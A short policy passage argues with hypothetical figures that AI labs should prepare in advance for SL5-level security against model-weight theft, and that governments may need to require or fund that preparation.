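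Preparing for SL5 can be worthwhile even when running at SL5 is not, because, as AI Lab Watch points out, a lab cannot switch to SL5 as soon as it needs to. Suppose there is a 30% chance that within a few years a lab will have a model whose theft would do $200 billion of damage. SL5 would then save $3 billion a year and cost $1.5 billion a year. If a prepared lab could switch in six months and an unprepared one would take three years, preparation would add two and a half years of protection, worth a net $3.75 billion. With a 30% chance of needing it, preparation is worth up to about $1.1 billion now. But a lab that counts only its own $4 billion loss would never choose to switch to SL5, so a government would probably have to require the preparation or pay for most of it.
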